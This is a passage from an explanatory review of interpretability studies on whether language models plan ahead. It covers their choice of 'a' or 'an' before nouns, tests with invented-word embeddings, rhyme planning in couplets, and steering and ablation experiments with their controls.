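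Another worry is that the noun features might promote "an" directly. Each feature adds a vector to the hidden state, and the vector for "accountant" might also raise the score of "an". Combined with a mechanism that promotes both articles whenever one is due, this would be enough to select the right one. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun features while holding all the model's other features at their original values, which blocks any indirect effect through those features. The effects became much weaker, and amplifying the noun features hurt as often as it helped. So the noun features seem to work partly by activating other features, such as ones that promote "an".

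Hanna and Ameisen also activated the noun features in the middle of unrelated children's stories. The models often wrote the noun, but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. They take this as further evidence that the noun features do not promote the articles by themselves. The result also suggests that the noun influences the article mainly where the sentence already needs an article.

### From an elephant to a whale

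Maar and colleagues tested articles differently, using the kind of steering they had applied to couplets. They chose ten pairs of nouns, or 20 if we count both directions of steering. The nouns in each pair are of the same kind, but one takes "an" and the other takes "a", such as "elephant" and "whale" or "eye" and "heart". Always answering "a" would therefore score only 50%.

For each noun, the researchers used 18 suggestive questions that strongly point to it. They selected these from a larger set written by Claude Opus 4.1, keeping only questions that at least two of three small models answered correctly. Much like the norms in the human studies, this filter ensures that the context makes the noun likely. They also used seven neutral questions per pair that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

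They used 13 of the suggestive questions for each noun to compute steering vectors. To get the vector from "elephant" to "whale", they subtracted the average hidden state for the elephant questions from the average for the whale questions and multiplied the difference by 1.5. They added the vector at a single position near the end of a new question, before the model began its answer, and again chose the layer and position where steering worked best.

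In all 23 models, steering towards a noun made it more common in the answers. Steering from "elephant" towards "whale" also made "an" rarer and "a" more common. Steering the other way did the opposite, so a general push towards "a" can't explain the shift. Even with steering, the target noun was much rarer in answers to questions suggesting the other noun than in answers to questions suggesting the target. The effect was stronger on neutral questions, especially in models trained to follow instructions.

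The neutral questions make good contrast pairs because the text is identical and only the steering differs. The prompts contained two worked examples, one with "a bicycle" and one with "an airplane", so each article appeared once. The airplane example always came last, which could have favoured "an" if models tend to copy the most recent example. But a constant preference would affect steered and unsteered answers alike, so it should not produce the shift between them.

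A harder problem is that the steering vector may include information about the article itself. The vector is the difference between the averages for the "elephant" questions, which lead to "an", and the "whale" questions, which lead to "a". Steering could then change the article directly, and the new article would make "whale" more likely because "a elephant" is ungrammatical.

Maar and colleagues checked for this in a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement with Gemma 3 27B. One question was "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" Steering from the answer 3 towards the answer 1 made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have affected the number as well as the verb.

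However, steering worked unusually well in that example. Across the test questions whose answer was 3, it produced "1" only 9% of the time. The check may also give a different result in other models, since the larger Qwen-3 models did tend to write "1" after "is". The noun pairs need their own check. A researcher could easily run one by adding "a" after a question about an elephant, without steering, and counting how often the model answers "whale".

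### "An accountant" as one long word

Perhaps a model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, so that choosing "an" is just the start of writing it. We wouldn't say that a model which splits "rabbit" into two tokens plans "bit" when it writes "rab", and the same reasoning would then apply to "an" and "accountant".

Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where the models show the same pattern. The reply is reasonable, but "there is 1" is also a common sequence of words. Invented nouns would be a stronger test, because the training text could not have paired them with an article. Putting an adjective before the noun would also help. In "an experienced doctor", the article depends on the adjective, so a model that had stored "a doctor" as a unit would tend to choose the wrong article.

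### One noun or many

The right article doesn't require a model to settle on a noun. In any model that follows the rule, the probability of "an" is the sum of the probabilities of all the continuations that begin with it:

P("an" | *x*) = Σ P("an" followed by *w* | *x*), over all words *w* that begin with a vowel sound

Suppose that a model, asked only for the job title of someone who handles financial records, gives these invented probabilities:

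| Job title | Probability | Article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| bookkeeper | 40% | a |
| accountant | 30% | an |
| auditor | 15% | an |
| actuary | 10% | an |
| controller | 5% | a |

A model that had already committed to the most likely noun, "bookkeeper", would write "a bookkeeper". If it instead weighed all the nouns, it would give "an" a probability of 55%. Always taking the most likely token would then lead it to write "an" and then "accountant". The choice of article would have influenced the choice of noun, even though the model had not selected "accountant" in advance.

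The human norms have the same property, since the 86% of people who continued the breezy-day sentence with "a" may not all have been thinking of a kite. DeLong and colleagues argued that readers activate several possible words to different degrees, which is closer to the weighted sum than to a single plan.

The Qwen-3 experiments answer part of this objection. Hanna and Ameisen removed or rewrote vague descriptions, and the larger models usually wrote the intended noun when given the right article. So in most sentences that needed "an", few other nouns beginning with a vowel can have contributed much to the probability of "an". This test can't show whether nouns such as "bookkeeper" were competitors before the article, because supplying "an" excluded them. The feature experiments provide stronger evidence because they show that representations related to the particular noun affect the article.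 But features for "auditor" could be active at the same time and also make "an" more likely.

Sentences like the one in the table could separate the two accounts. A researcher would first ask the model for the job title without an article, then pick descriptions for which the most likely noun takes one article but most of the total probability belongs to nouns that take the other. If the model writes the article that fits the most likely noun, it has probably settled on a word before writing the article. If it writes the other article, it has anticipated the possible nouns without choosing one. Setting only the "accountant" features to zero would also help. In the invented example, a model that had not chosen a noun should then lower the probability of "an" from 55% to about 36%, the result of removing "accountant" and rescaling the rest. A model that had settled on "accountant" should instead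 return to its usual preference for "a" or switch to the article of its next choice.

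## Invented words with no learned probability

A model that has stored "an accountant" as a unit can choose the right article without using the noun's first sound. But it can't have stored an article for a word it has never seen. If it correctly writes "an" before an invented word, it must be applying something it learned from other words.

### The wug test

The method comes from Berko's 1958 study, *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*. Berko showed children aged four to seven a picture of a birdlike animal called a "wug" and asked what two of them would be. A child who says "witches" may have memorised the word, but a child who turns "gutch" into "gutches" must have a rule. 91% of the children said "wugs" and 91% said "glasses", but only 36% said "tasses" for more than one "tass", so many of them had apparently memorised "glasses".

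Invented words can still remind people of real ones. When Berko asked adults for the past tense of "gling", 75% answered "glang" or "glung", on the pattern of "sang" and "clung". Language models do something similar. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) had GPT-J turn invented adjectives into nouns, and for "pepulative" it favored "pepulativeness" over "pepulativity". They attribute such choices to similar words in the training text, where "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26.

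A model can also infer the answer from an invented word's spelling. In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024), models usually judged correctly whether sentences with invented nouns were grammatical, even without training on those nouns, probably because a final "s" marked the plural. Spelling could also indicate whether an invented noun takes "a" or "an". If a model's vocabulary splits "ulder" into "ul" and "der", the model may have often seen "ul" after "an" at the start of other words.

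### Finding the direction for "an"

In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) created new words by inventing embeddings instead of spelling them out. An embedding is the vector that represents a token before the first layer processes it. They tested three small models: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 3 1B.

They collected tokens that follow "a" or "an" in Wikipedia and kept those that took the same article at least 95% of the time. They then trained a linear classifier to tell from a token's embedding which article it takes. They trained it on about 9,000 to 10,000 ordinary tokens, such as "banana" and "apple", for which the first letter predicts the right article, and tested it only on exceptions, such as "hour" and "university". The classifier got all 41 exceptions right for Llama, 39 of 41 for Qwen and 49 of 50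 for Gemma, so it was not relying on spelling.

The classifier's weights define a direction *d* in the space of embeddings. When Kim and Lee removed this direction from every embedding, a new classifier did no better than chance. Nearly all the information about which article a word takes therefore lies along *d*.

But *d* may mark words that tend to follow "an" rather than represent sound, because Kim and Lee labelled the tokens by the articles before them, not by their pronunciation. The models also use the same vector to represent an input token and to score that token as a possible next word, so a direction shared by "apple" and "hour" would help to predict both after "an".

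### Five hundred new words

To make an invented word, Kim and Lee drew a random vector *z* from a bell-shaped distribution with the same mean and covariance as the embeddings of real words. They then replaced its component along *d* with an amount α of their choosing:

*z*(α) = *z* − (*z* · *d*)*d* + α*d*

They did this for 500 vectors, giving each 30 values of α, from below the average for words that take "a" to above the average for words that take "an". Versions of the same invented word therefore differ only along *d*. The vectors were about as far from the centre of the vocabulary as real words are, but much less similar to their nearest neighbours. For Llama, the average similarity to the nearest word was 0.23, against 0.68 for real words, where 1 means the same direction. The invented words therefore have no close relative like "manipulative" that the model could treat them like.

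Each model then had to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …", with the invented word as the noun. The Chinese does not indicate which English article to use. Kim and Lee supplied the start of the translation, "I saw", and measured P("an") − P("a") for the next token.

In all three models, this difference was strongly negative when α was at the average for words that take "a", and positive when α was at the average for words that take "an". The most likely next token was "a" for almost all the invented words in the first case, and "an" for most of them in the second.

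The preference for "an" was weaker than the preference for "a", which Kim and Lee attribute to "a" being more common in English. A simplified formula shows which part of the baseline an invented word removes:

log(P("an") / P("a")) = general preference + memory of this noun + effect of *d*

For an invented word, the memory term is zero, but the general preference for "a" remains. Suppose this preference is −1 and *d* contributes −3 at one end and +3 at the other. If "a" and "an" are the only options, P("an") − P("a") is −0.96 at one end and +0.76 at the other. The general preference causes this unevenness, not a weaker effect of *d* on words that take "an". The preference is the same for every version of a word, so it can't explain why the article changes with α.

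The invented words still contain one thing learned from real words, *d* itself. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, avoided this in a study of singular and plural. They added two new embeddings to the 2B and 4B versions of Qwen3-VL, which accept images, and trained only those embeddings. Both words appeared in the same captions, such as "Look at the …", but one came with pictures of a single creature and the other with pictures of several. The models then chose the matching verb more often than chance, though less often than for real nouns. The verb came after the noun, so the study did not test planning, but it shows that a new word can acquire a grammatical property without appearing next to the words that usually signal it.

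### The noun is already in the prompt

The translation test is seriously limited as evidence of planning because the prompt contains the noun, so the model only has to take account of a word it is about to copy, not choose one. Kim and Lee also report only the article, not whether the model then wrote the invented word. The test therefore shows that a word the prompt makes predictable can affect the word before it.

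This probably explains much of the contrast with the Qwen-3 models, the smallest of which always wrote "a" before the name of a job or an object. Size alone can't explain it, since Gemma 3 1B is smaller than the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model. In the translation test, attention can retrieve the noun directly from the prompt, but the Qwen-3 models had to work out "accountant" from "someone who handles financial records" before choosing the article. Hanna and Ameisen found that the smallest models seldom had any features for the noun active at that point, although they often produced the noun once given the right article. They seem to work out the noun too late to affect the article.

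GPT-2, an older model, behaved similarly when the prompt supplied the noun. *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a search for prompts that would make the model write "an". In the prompt that worked with the large version, the narrator picks a pear from a pear tree, and the text then ends with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a probability of 64% as the next word. Patching experiments suggested that the model retrieved "apple" around layer 26, and that a single neuron in layer 31 then promoted "an". In about 10 million tokens of general text, however, "an" occurred 12,000 times but was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times.

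Counting only top predictions makes models look worse at predicting "an" than they are. If the noun raises the probability of "an" from 5% to 45% while "a" stays at 50%, the top prediction is still "a". Hanna and Ameisen scored the Qwen-3 models by their top predictions, so a model that scored zero could still be somewhat sensitive to the noun. This can't be the whole explanation, because "an" was the top prediction for most of the invented words that required it. The models also come from different families. Running the translation test on the smallest Qwen-3 models would show whether they can choose the article when the prompt supplies the noun.

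### Predicting the noun in ordinary text

Kim and Lee also ran an experiment in which the prompt does not supply the noun. They took pairs of consecutive Wikipedia sentences in which the second contained "a" or "an", and saved the hidden state just before the article. In a passage about a comic book character who "appears in Multiversity as a member of the Justice League", this is the state at "as". They then trained a Future Lens map to predict the word after the article from this state. A Future Lens map uses one hidden state to predict tokens beyond the next one.

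In late layers, the map's top five predictions included the correct word about 90% of the time in all three models. The map did much worse at random positions in similar text. Kim and Lee conclude that the models forecast the coming word and use that forecast to choose the article.

However, the random positions were not a close match. Kim and Lee kept a position in either set only if the model's top prediction was correct for both the next token and the one after it. But a top prediction can have a probability of 30% or 95%, and they report no matching on probability or on the type of word. In one of their random examples, the map has to predict "particles" from the position before "atomic". "Particles" is likely largely because of the word "atomic", which the model has not yet read. An article gives much less information about the word after it, so that word should be easier to predict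 from the position before the article, even if the model doesn't use the noun to choose between "a" and "an".

The word "the" would be a better comparison. It also comes before nouns and reveals little about them, but its spelling doesn't depend on the next word. If the map predicts equally likely nouns just as well from the position before "the", the high score before "a" and "an" isn't specific evidence of how the model chooses articles.

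The filter also skews the sample toward predictable words, because it discards every case where the model's top prediction for the noun was wrong. Wikipedia is full of stock phrases like "is an American", which a model might treat as a unit. This experiment therefore brings back the learned probabilities that the invented words were meant to remove.

### Changing the article through the forecast

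A noun can be predictable without the model using it, so Kim and Lee also ran the map in reverse. The map multiplies a hidden state by a matrix *W* and adds a constant vector. Kim and Lee required *W* to be orthogonal, so it can rotate or reflect vectors but not stretch them, and its transpose *W*ᵀ undoes it. Applying *W*ᵀ to *d* gives a direction in the hidden state before the article that should represent whether the forecast word takes "an".

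They took 1,000 examples in which the model preferred "a" and 1,000 in which it preferred "an", and set the component along this direction to the average for the other article. At the best layers, this switched the model's preferred article in 84 to 90% of cases. They repeated the experiment with a much larger Llama model and with models trained for French and Italian:

| Model | Correct word in top five, before an article | Same, at random positions | Articles switched |
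| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three small models, English | about 90% | much lower | 84–90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, English | 81.8% | 45.1% | 86.1% |
| Lucie 7B, French | 94.8% | 57.0% | 74.9% |
| Minerva 7B, Italian | 91.4% | 36.9% | 66.3% |

The switches show that the direction affects the article, but this effect may not depend on a forecast of the noun. Nouns that directly follow "an" begin with a vowel sound, so the map can improve its predictions just by learning that a hidden state about to produce "an" leads to such nouns. The map would then associate the difference between the two articles with *d*, and running it in reverse would recover that difference. The intervention would push the model directly towards the other article, whatever noun it expected.

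The timing fits this explanation. In the 70B model, intervening switched the article only in the last few layers, after the point where the map could first predict the noun. But a forecast that the model uses only at the end would also produce this pattern. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could remove from the reversed direction whatever directly raises the score of one article over the other, then check whether the intervention still switches the article. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their method does not identify the exact computations behind the choice.

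### Other languages and questions about sound

Kim and Lee repeated the test with invented embeddings in four other languages, using a different model for each. The French model chose between the full article (*le* or *la*) and *l'*, and the Italian model between *un* and *uno*. The Korean and Turkish models chose between forms of an ending that follows the noun. Moving the invented embedding along that language's direction shifted the choice in all four. The Korean and Turkish results can't be evidence of planning, since the model has already written the noun when it chooses the ending.

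They also asked the English models directly whether an invented noun began with a vowel sound. Changing α had only weak and inconsistent effects on the answers. The models may encode a word's sound but be unable to use that information to answer the question, or *d* may represent which article a word takes rather than how it is pronounced. In either case, the models could still use *d* to choose an article in advance.

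### Making the model choose among invented words

A test of planning would have to make the model choose the invented word as well as fit an article to it. One way would be to define four invented job names in the prompt, two with embeddings that call for "a" and two with embeddings that call for "an". The prompt would then describe a person with one of these jobs and stop just before the article. Definitions like "*X* means someone who repairs clocks" would introduce each word without showing its article. Shuffling the words among the definitions would ensure that no word was more likely than another on average.

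To choose the right article consistently, the model would have to identify the noun from its definition before writing the article. If a small model passed the translation test but failed this one, that would suggest it can match an article to a noun but has trouble identifying the noun in time.

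## Steering and ablating the supposed plan

A model that improvises can lose "rabbit" from the end of its line just as easily as one that plans. Take the earlier invented example, in which a model writes one of three sets of middle words after the carrot line and ends 52% of its lines in "rabbit". Suppose that a researcher suppresses the features for "rabbit" at the line break, and only 10% of the lines now end that way. Two quite different changes could produce this drop:

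| Middle words | Before | If only the last step changes | If only the middle words change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| His hunger was like a starving | 50%, then "rabbit" 80% of the time | 50%, then 17% | 8%, then 80% |
| His hunger was a powerful | 30%, then 1% | 30%, then 0.05% | 88%, then 1% |
| He hopped across the garden like a | 20%, then 60% | 20%, then 7% | 4%, then 60% |
| All lines ending in "rabbit" | 52% | 10% | 10% |

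If only the last step changes, the model writes the same middle words as before, and the suppression lowers the log-odds of "rabbit" by 3 when the model reaches the last word. An improvising model could behave like this. If only the middle words change, the model is as likely as before to write "rabbit" after "like a starving", but it rarely writes "like a starving", which would be backward planning. A rise in "habit" wouldn't distinguish these cases, because the probability that "rabbit" loses has to go to other words.

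The middle words are therefore more informative than the ending. Steering towards a word that was unlikely to begin with also helps. If the model then ends its line with a word that neither rhymes nor fits the subject, the word's prior probability can't be the reason.

The position of the change matters too. The hidden state at the line break directly determines only the next token, "His". It can affect the last word only if later positions use information from it through attention, or if it changes the words in between. Changing the hidden state at every position is a weaker test of planning, because the added vector may simply raise the score of "rabbit" each time the model picks a token.

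### Turning "rabbit" down and "green" up

To decide which features to change, Lindsey and colleagues built a more interpretable substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which 30 million features replace the feed-forward networks. They then traced which features contributed to the output "rabbit". Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. Those features then activated others at the end of the second line that promote "rabbit". Because the substitute is imperfect, the team treated this account as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them, so they could not choose labels to fit the results.

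Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model much more likely to end the line on another word, such as "habit". The middle words also changed in the altered line that Maar and colleagues give, "His hunger was a powerful habit", which drops the comparison with an animal. This fits Lindsey and colleagues' finding, from tracing the word "like" in the original line, that the "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features that are active before phrases such as "like a".

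In another experiment, they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it" and has little to do with a hungry man who wants a carrot, so its baseline probability must be tiny. The intervention could still make the model end the line with "green". The word also can't follow "His hunger was like a starving", so a grammatical line that ends in "green" needs different words in the middle.

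Adding the "green" feature might work like mentioning the colour in the prompt, which makes a model more likely to use the word again whether or not it plans. If so, the position of the feature shouldn't matter much. But when Lindsey and colleagues made the same change at one position after another, it affected the last word only at the line break. This is also evidence against a general disturbance, since the same kind of change had no such effect at neighbouring positions. However, Ma and Rui's patching experiments suggest that the line break may be important only in some models.

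The position test does not rule out that the model stores a candidate word at the line break and uses it only when the line is about to end. To see whether the whole line changed, Lindsey and colleagues had the model regenerate it under each intervention, with 500 samples per experiment. They report estimated probabilities for the last words and show example lines for the most likely ones. The evidence about words in the middle of the line therefore consists mostly of examples.

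They also added the features for "rabbit" and "green" to a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases, which would be 35 out of 50 if every poem received both words. Here are some of the results they show:

| Subject of the first line | Original last word | Second line with "rabbit" added | Second line with "green" added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moonlight | night | "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" | "Upon the meadow's verdant green" |
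| Rain | all | "Soft and slow like a timid hare" | "And all the world is wet and green" |
| Books | might | "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit" | "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green" |

The line about books is the best evidence of backward planning here. Pages don't normally hop, and "hop and bounce" makes sense mainly as preparation for the rabbit. "Upon the meadow's verdant" also leads naturally to "green". But in another example, about a bot named Claude, the line became "Who loved to chat like a rabbit", where "loved to chat" doesn't prepare for the animal. The line about rain ends in "hare", so the feature may sometimes push the model towards the idea of a rabbit without making it use that word.

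The 70% success rate is hard to attribute to prior probability, because few poems about rain or books would otherwise end in "rabbit". It shows that the line break can hold a plan inserted by a researcher, but it doesn't show that the model had made its own plan in each of those poems. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their substitute model may lack features for some words, or that Claude 3.5 Haiku may not always plan. Suppressing "rabbit" in the carrot poem is better evidence that the model makes its own plans, because it had activated the "rabbit" features without intervention. However, that test used negative steering, which pushes the model away from the word and is a stronger intervention than setting the features to zero.

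Maar and colleagues object that the evidence rests on a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so outsiders cannot reproduce them. Lindsey and colleagues also describe their case studies as a biased sample, because their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### From carrots to cheese

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the carrot experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 using natural language autoencoders. In each autoencoder, one language model turns a hidden state into an English description, and another turns the description back into a hidden state. The researchers train both models so that the reconstructed state resembles the original.

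This makes it possible to steer by editing text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of the line break and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted the original and edited descriptions into hidden states and took the difference Δ between them. They then changed the model's hidden state *h* at the line break, at a single layer:

*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

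The bars denote the length of a vector, so α = 0.5 means adding a vector half as long as the hidden state. At that strength and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. One line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The steering worked only about half the time. Even at the higher strengths, fewer than 80% of the lines ended in "mouse" or "house", because some were partly garbled. One completion compared the hunger to "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", where both words appear in the middle of the line, as they might if the vector made them more likely throughout the line.

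The edit may have changed the poem's topic rather than a plan. Cheese suggests mice much as carrots suggest rabbits, so replacing carrots with cheese could produce a mouse even if the hidden state at the line break represented only the topic. "House" is harder to explain by cheese alone, but it goes naturally with "mouse", and the edit had also inserted it into the description.

The loss of the rhyme gives some support to the planning account. The model could still read "grab it", yet neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with it. If the edit had changed only the topic, the model should have kept the rhyme, perhaps by ending a line about a mouse with "habit". However, the edit also replaced "habit", the other obvious rhyme, and a strong enough push towards mice might override the rhyme without changing any plan.

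The middle words do little to show whether the model planned the ending. "Like a ferocious" leads to "mouse" no better than "like a starving" did, and either phrase could precede either animal. Lines that end in "house" might be more revealing, because "like a starving house" makes little sense.

Separate edits would distinguish the two explanations better:

- Change only "carrots" to "cheese". If "mouse" still replaces "rabbit", the topic is enough.
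- Change only "rabbit" and "habit", and leave the carrots alone. If "mouse" and "house" still appear, the topic is not the main cause.
- Change "rabbit" to something unrelated to food or animals, such as "green". Success would be hard to attribute to the topic, and the middle words would have to change.

The descriptions are an unreliable guide to what the hidden state contains. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that they can invent details, and the description of this couplet included a phrase about a white jacket that appears nowhere in the prompt. The model that writes the description could also infer "rabbit" from the carrot and the rhyme. Steering doesn't fully answer this objection, because although a vector made from text about mice makes the model write about mice, this could happen even if the original hidden state held no plan for a rabbit.

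Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried replacing the hidden state with the one reconstructed from the edited description, scaled to the original length. This test is more precise because it doesn't add an exaggerated difference to the state. The replacement had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6, but it consistently made Claude 3.5 Haiku produce "mouse" when applied at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. One possible reason is that the newer model's plan lies at another layer or is spread over several tokens. So far, the evidence for planning in this couplet is weaker for the newer model than for the older one.

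### Searching for plans in computer code

Both Anthropic studies began with a word that the researchers already suspected. Nainani and colleagues wanted a procedure that could search any output for plans. It applies two criteria to each feature:

- **Future-token encoding.** The feature must point to a word that the model writes later. To check this, they multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores, and see whether the later word is among the tokens it promotes most.
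- **Precursor influence.** Subtracting the feature at an early position must change the next token and at least one other middle word, and remove the target from the output.

Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so testing every feature at every position would take too long. The procedure first finds a smaller set, usually 20,000 to 30,000 feature-position pairs, that accounts for most of the model's prediction of the next token. It discards pairs that don't point to a later word and groups the rest by the word they point to. It then suppresses each group at several strengths. If a group passes, the procedure works backwards to find the earliest position where the plan is present. A feature that affects the target only when the target is due counts as improvisation. This search found no plan in Gemma-2-2B's version of the carrot couplet.

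The researchers found more signs of planning in code. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second value. It had written `return sorted(marks` and was about to continue with `, key=lambda x: x[1])`. Python counts from zero, so the `1` selects the second value. While the model was choosing the comma, a feature linked to the later `1` was already active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead. The resulting code is valid, but it sorts by the wrong value and fails the task's tests.

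Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model writes the comma because it plans to write "1". That is plausible, but the example is a weak test of their second criterion. Once the model closes the bracket, the function ends without the middle words or the "1", so changing a single token satisfies all three parts of the criterion. Any disturbance that made the model leave out the sorting key would do the same. Subtracting random features of the same strength would show how often that happens.

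A better example comes from a comparison with the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which was not trained to follow instructions. The task was to compute tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The base version wrote a wrong formula, and the procedure found features for both a "2", which belongs in the correct formula, and a minus sign, which does not. Suppressing the minus-sign features made the model write the correct formula, which a random disturbance would be unlikely to do.

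The procedure labels two kinds of case "can't say". In the first, the target already appears in the prompt, so the model may just be attending to it there. In another programming task, for example, suppressing features for the word "for" removed a loop from the code, but the prompt already contained "for". In the second, the output turns to nonsense under steering. When the researchers suppressed a minus sign in one program, the target disappeared along with everything else, and the model filled line after line with quotation marks.

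Excluding targets that appear in the prompt only partly controls for prior probability. The digit "1" doesn't appear in the sorting prompt, but the request to sort by the second value makes it very likely in the answer. "Rabbit" isn't in the carrot prompt either. The rule would also exclude cases where a model plans to reuse a word from its prompt. Measuring each target's baseline probability and reporting results separately for likely and unlikely targets would avoid both problems.

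Nainani and colleagues ran the procedure on 60 tasks that the instruction-trained model could solve. It labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. The base version solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. This could mean that planning is harder for the base version, or just that the planning tasks are harder programs.

### Steering with the difference between two averages

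The steering that Maar and colleagues used for nouns such as "elephant" and "whale" doesn't depend on finding the right feature. For rhymes, steering from "-ee" to "-ight" uses the vector

*s* = 1.5 × (average *h* for first lines in "-ight" − average *h* for first lines in "-ee")

Here *h* is the hidden state at one layer, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break. Averaging over 85 lines per family cancels much of what is particular to each line and leaves what they share. The researchers checked the lines by hand and replaced sets in which too many lines ended in the same word, so that the vector would represent the whole rhyme family and not just the word "night".

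In most of the 23 models, steered lines ended in the new rhyme family about as often as unsteered lines ended in the expected one. The main exceptions were two base models that rhymed poorly even without steering. The effect is large even though the first line makes the new rhyme unlikely, since a line ending in "-ee" would not normally be followed by one that rhymes with "light".

Maar and colleagues also test whether steering changes the middle words. They take a finished couplet written without steering and run it through the model twice, once with steering and once without. At each position in the second line, they compare the next-token probabilities from the two runs. The preceding words are the same in both runs, so the comparison measures the effect of the steering itself. In two separately written lines, one different word near the start could cause all the later differences.

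They measure how often the most likely token changes, and how often the two sets of probabilities are far apart. For the latter they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ *P*(token) × log [ *P*(token) / *P*_steered(token) ], over all tokens

They count a position as changed if D is greater than 1. For example, if the unsteered model is certain of the next word and steering lowers that word's probability to 37%, D is about 1 (using natural logarithms). They also record how early in the line the first change occurs.

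In one couplet, steering Gemma 3 27B from "-ee" to "-ight" changed the most likely token after the first word, "Now", from "it" to "all". The divergence was still below 1 at that point, but it was above 1 by the comma later in the line. Overall, larger models and those trained to follow instructions tended to show more changed positions. The timing of the first change differed much less between model sizes.

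These measures need their own baseline. They include every token in the second line, so if a model changed only the rhyme word of an eight-token line, one position in eight would still count as changed. Leaving out the last word would fix this. A more basic problem is that the measures count any change, whether or not it helps the line reach the new rhyme. A vector of the same length in a random direction might also change many predictions. The regeneration test described earlier better shows whether the new words lead to the rhyme.

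Maar and colleagues also used four couplets to trace how steering at the line break works in Gemma 2 9B. They ran the model without steering, but replaced the outputs of the two rhyme-carrying attention heads mentioned earlier with their outputs from a steered run. This alone reproduced between 59% and 93% of the shift from the original continuation to the steered one. In the second line, the two heads attend only to the first line's last word and the line break. A general disturbance would be unlikely to act through so few heads and positions, so the steering probably acts on a mechanism that the model uses for rhyming.

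A different kind of vector gave similar results. Maar and colleagues steered with the difference between the directions of two sparse autoencoder features, one that responds to words rhyming with "night" and one that responds to words rhyming with "deep". After a first line ending in "weep", 832 of 1,000 steered second lines ended in "-ight". Without steering, the sample lines all ended in "keep".

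Steering towards a specific word was harder. Maar and colleagues tried to steer Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B towards either "night" or "light" after a line that ended in "tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so steering the rhyme sound would not favour either one. They built the steering vector from first lines that led to one of the two words in at least 80% of 500 attempts, which left only a handful of lines for each word. Steering changed the probability of a word by at most 20 percentage points in the smaller model and 50 in the larger one.

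The weaker effect suggests that, at the line break, these models represent the rhyme family more clearly than the exact word. But a vector built from so few lines is imprecise, so the test may understate what the models represent. It may also overstate it, because a first line that almost always leads to "night" is probably about darkness, so even the 50-point change could come partly from the topic.

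### Putting "night" into a children's story

Before any steering begins, a story that has just introduced a girl on a walk restricts the next few words much less than a rhyming couplet restricts its last word. Hanna and Ameisen therefore used children's stories to test the features they suspected of planning short phrases such as "in the night".

They first searched the Qwen-3 models' couplets for features that promoted the rhyme word before the model wrote it. For each model, they chose the ten words with the most such features. They then activated those features at three, five or seven times their original strength while the model continued story fragments of 5 to 15 tokens. An output counted as successful only if it contained the target word, was coherent up to that word, and had earlier words changed to suit it.

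A program checked for the target word, and a Claude model judged coherence. Claude agreed with the researchers on 80% of the 100 examples they also judged by hand, and most of the disagreements were incoherent texts that Claude had accepted. Claude was unreliable at judging whether the middle words suited the target, so the researchers judged that themselves for 100 outputs per model.

The fluency check made a big difference because strong steering could make a model write the target where it didn't fit, or write nothing else. One example in the instructions for the Claude judge starts with "there was a day" and ends in "day of day day day". A count of target words alone would treat such texts as successes. Larger models produced the target and adapted the text more often, but their texts were no more coherent than those of small models. The need to meet all three conditions accounts for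 the low success rate given earlier, about 10% in the best model.

Some of the successes do look like preparation. Steering towards "dream" produced "a recurring dream" and "American dream", where the preceding word strongly suggests "dream". The story setting makes these results hard to attribute to the prior probability of "dream".

However, a high rate of adapted text among coherent outputs that contain the target is partly a result of selection. Almost any sensible sentence containing "night" has suitable words before it, such as "in the" or "late at". If steering merely inserted the word at random places, the coherence check would keep the outputs where it happened to fit. Hanna and Ameisen reduce this problem by excluding outputs that match the unsteered story right up to the target. It would also help to collect unsteered stories that contain "night" and judge their middle words in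 the same way. The 10% figure is less open to this objection because it also counts the failures.

### Controls for an intervention

A large enough change to a hidden state will alter the output whatever the change represents, so the minimum control is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector, added at the same layer and position. This control is fairly easy to beat because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions has little to do with anything the model represents. Vectors for other real words are a stricter control. If steering towards "window" produced "green" as often as steering towards "green" did, the vector for "green" would not be specific to that word. Hanna and Ameisen compared their article features with random active features, a control somewhere between these two in strictness.

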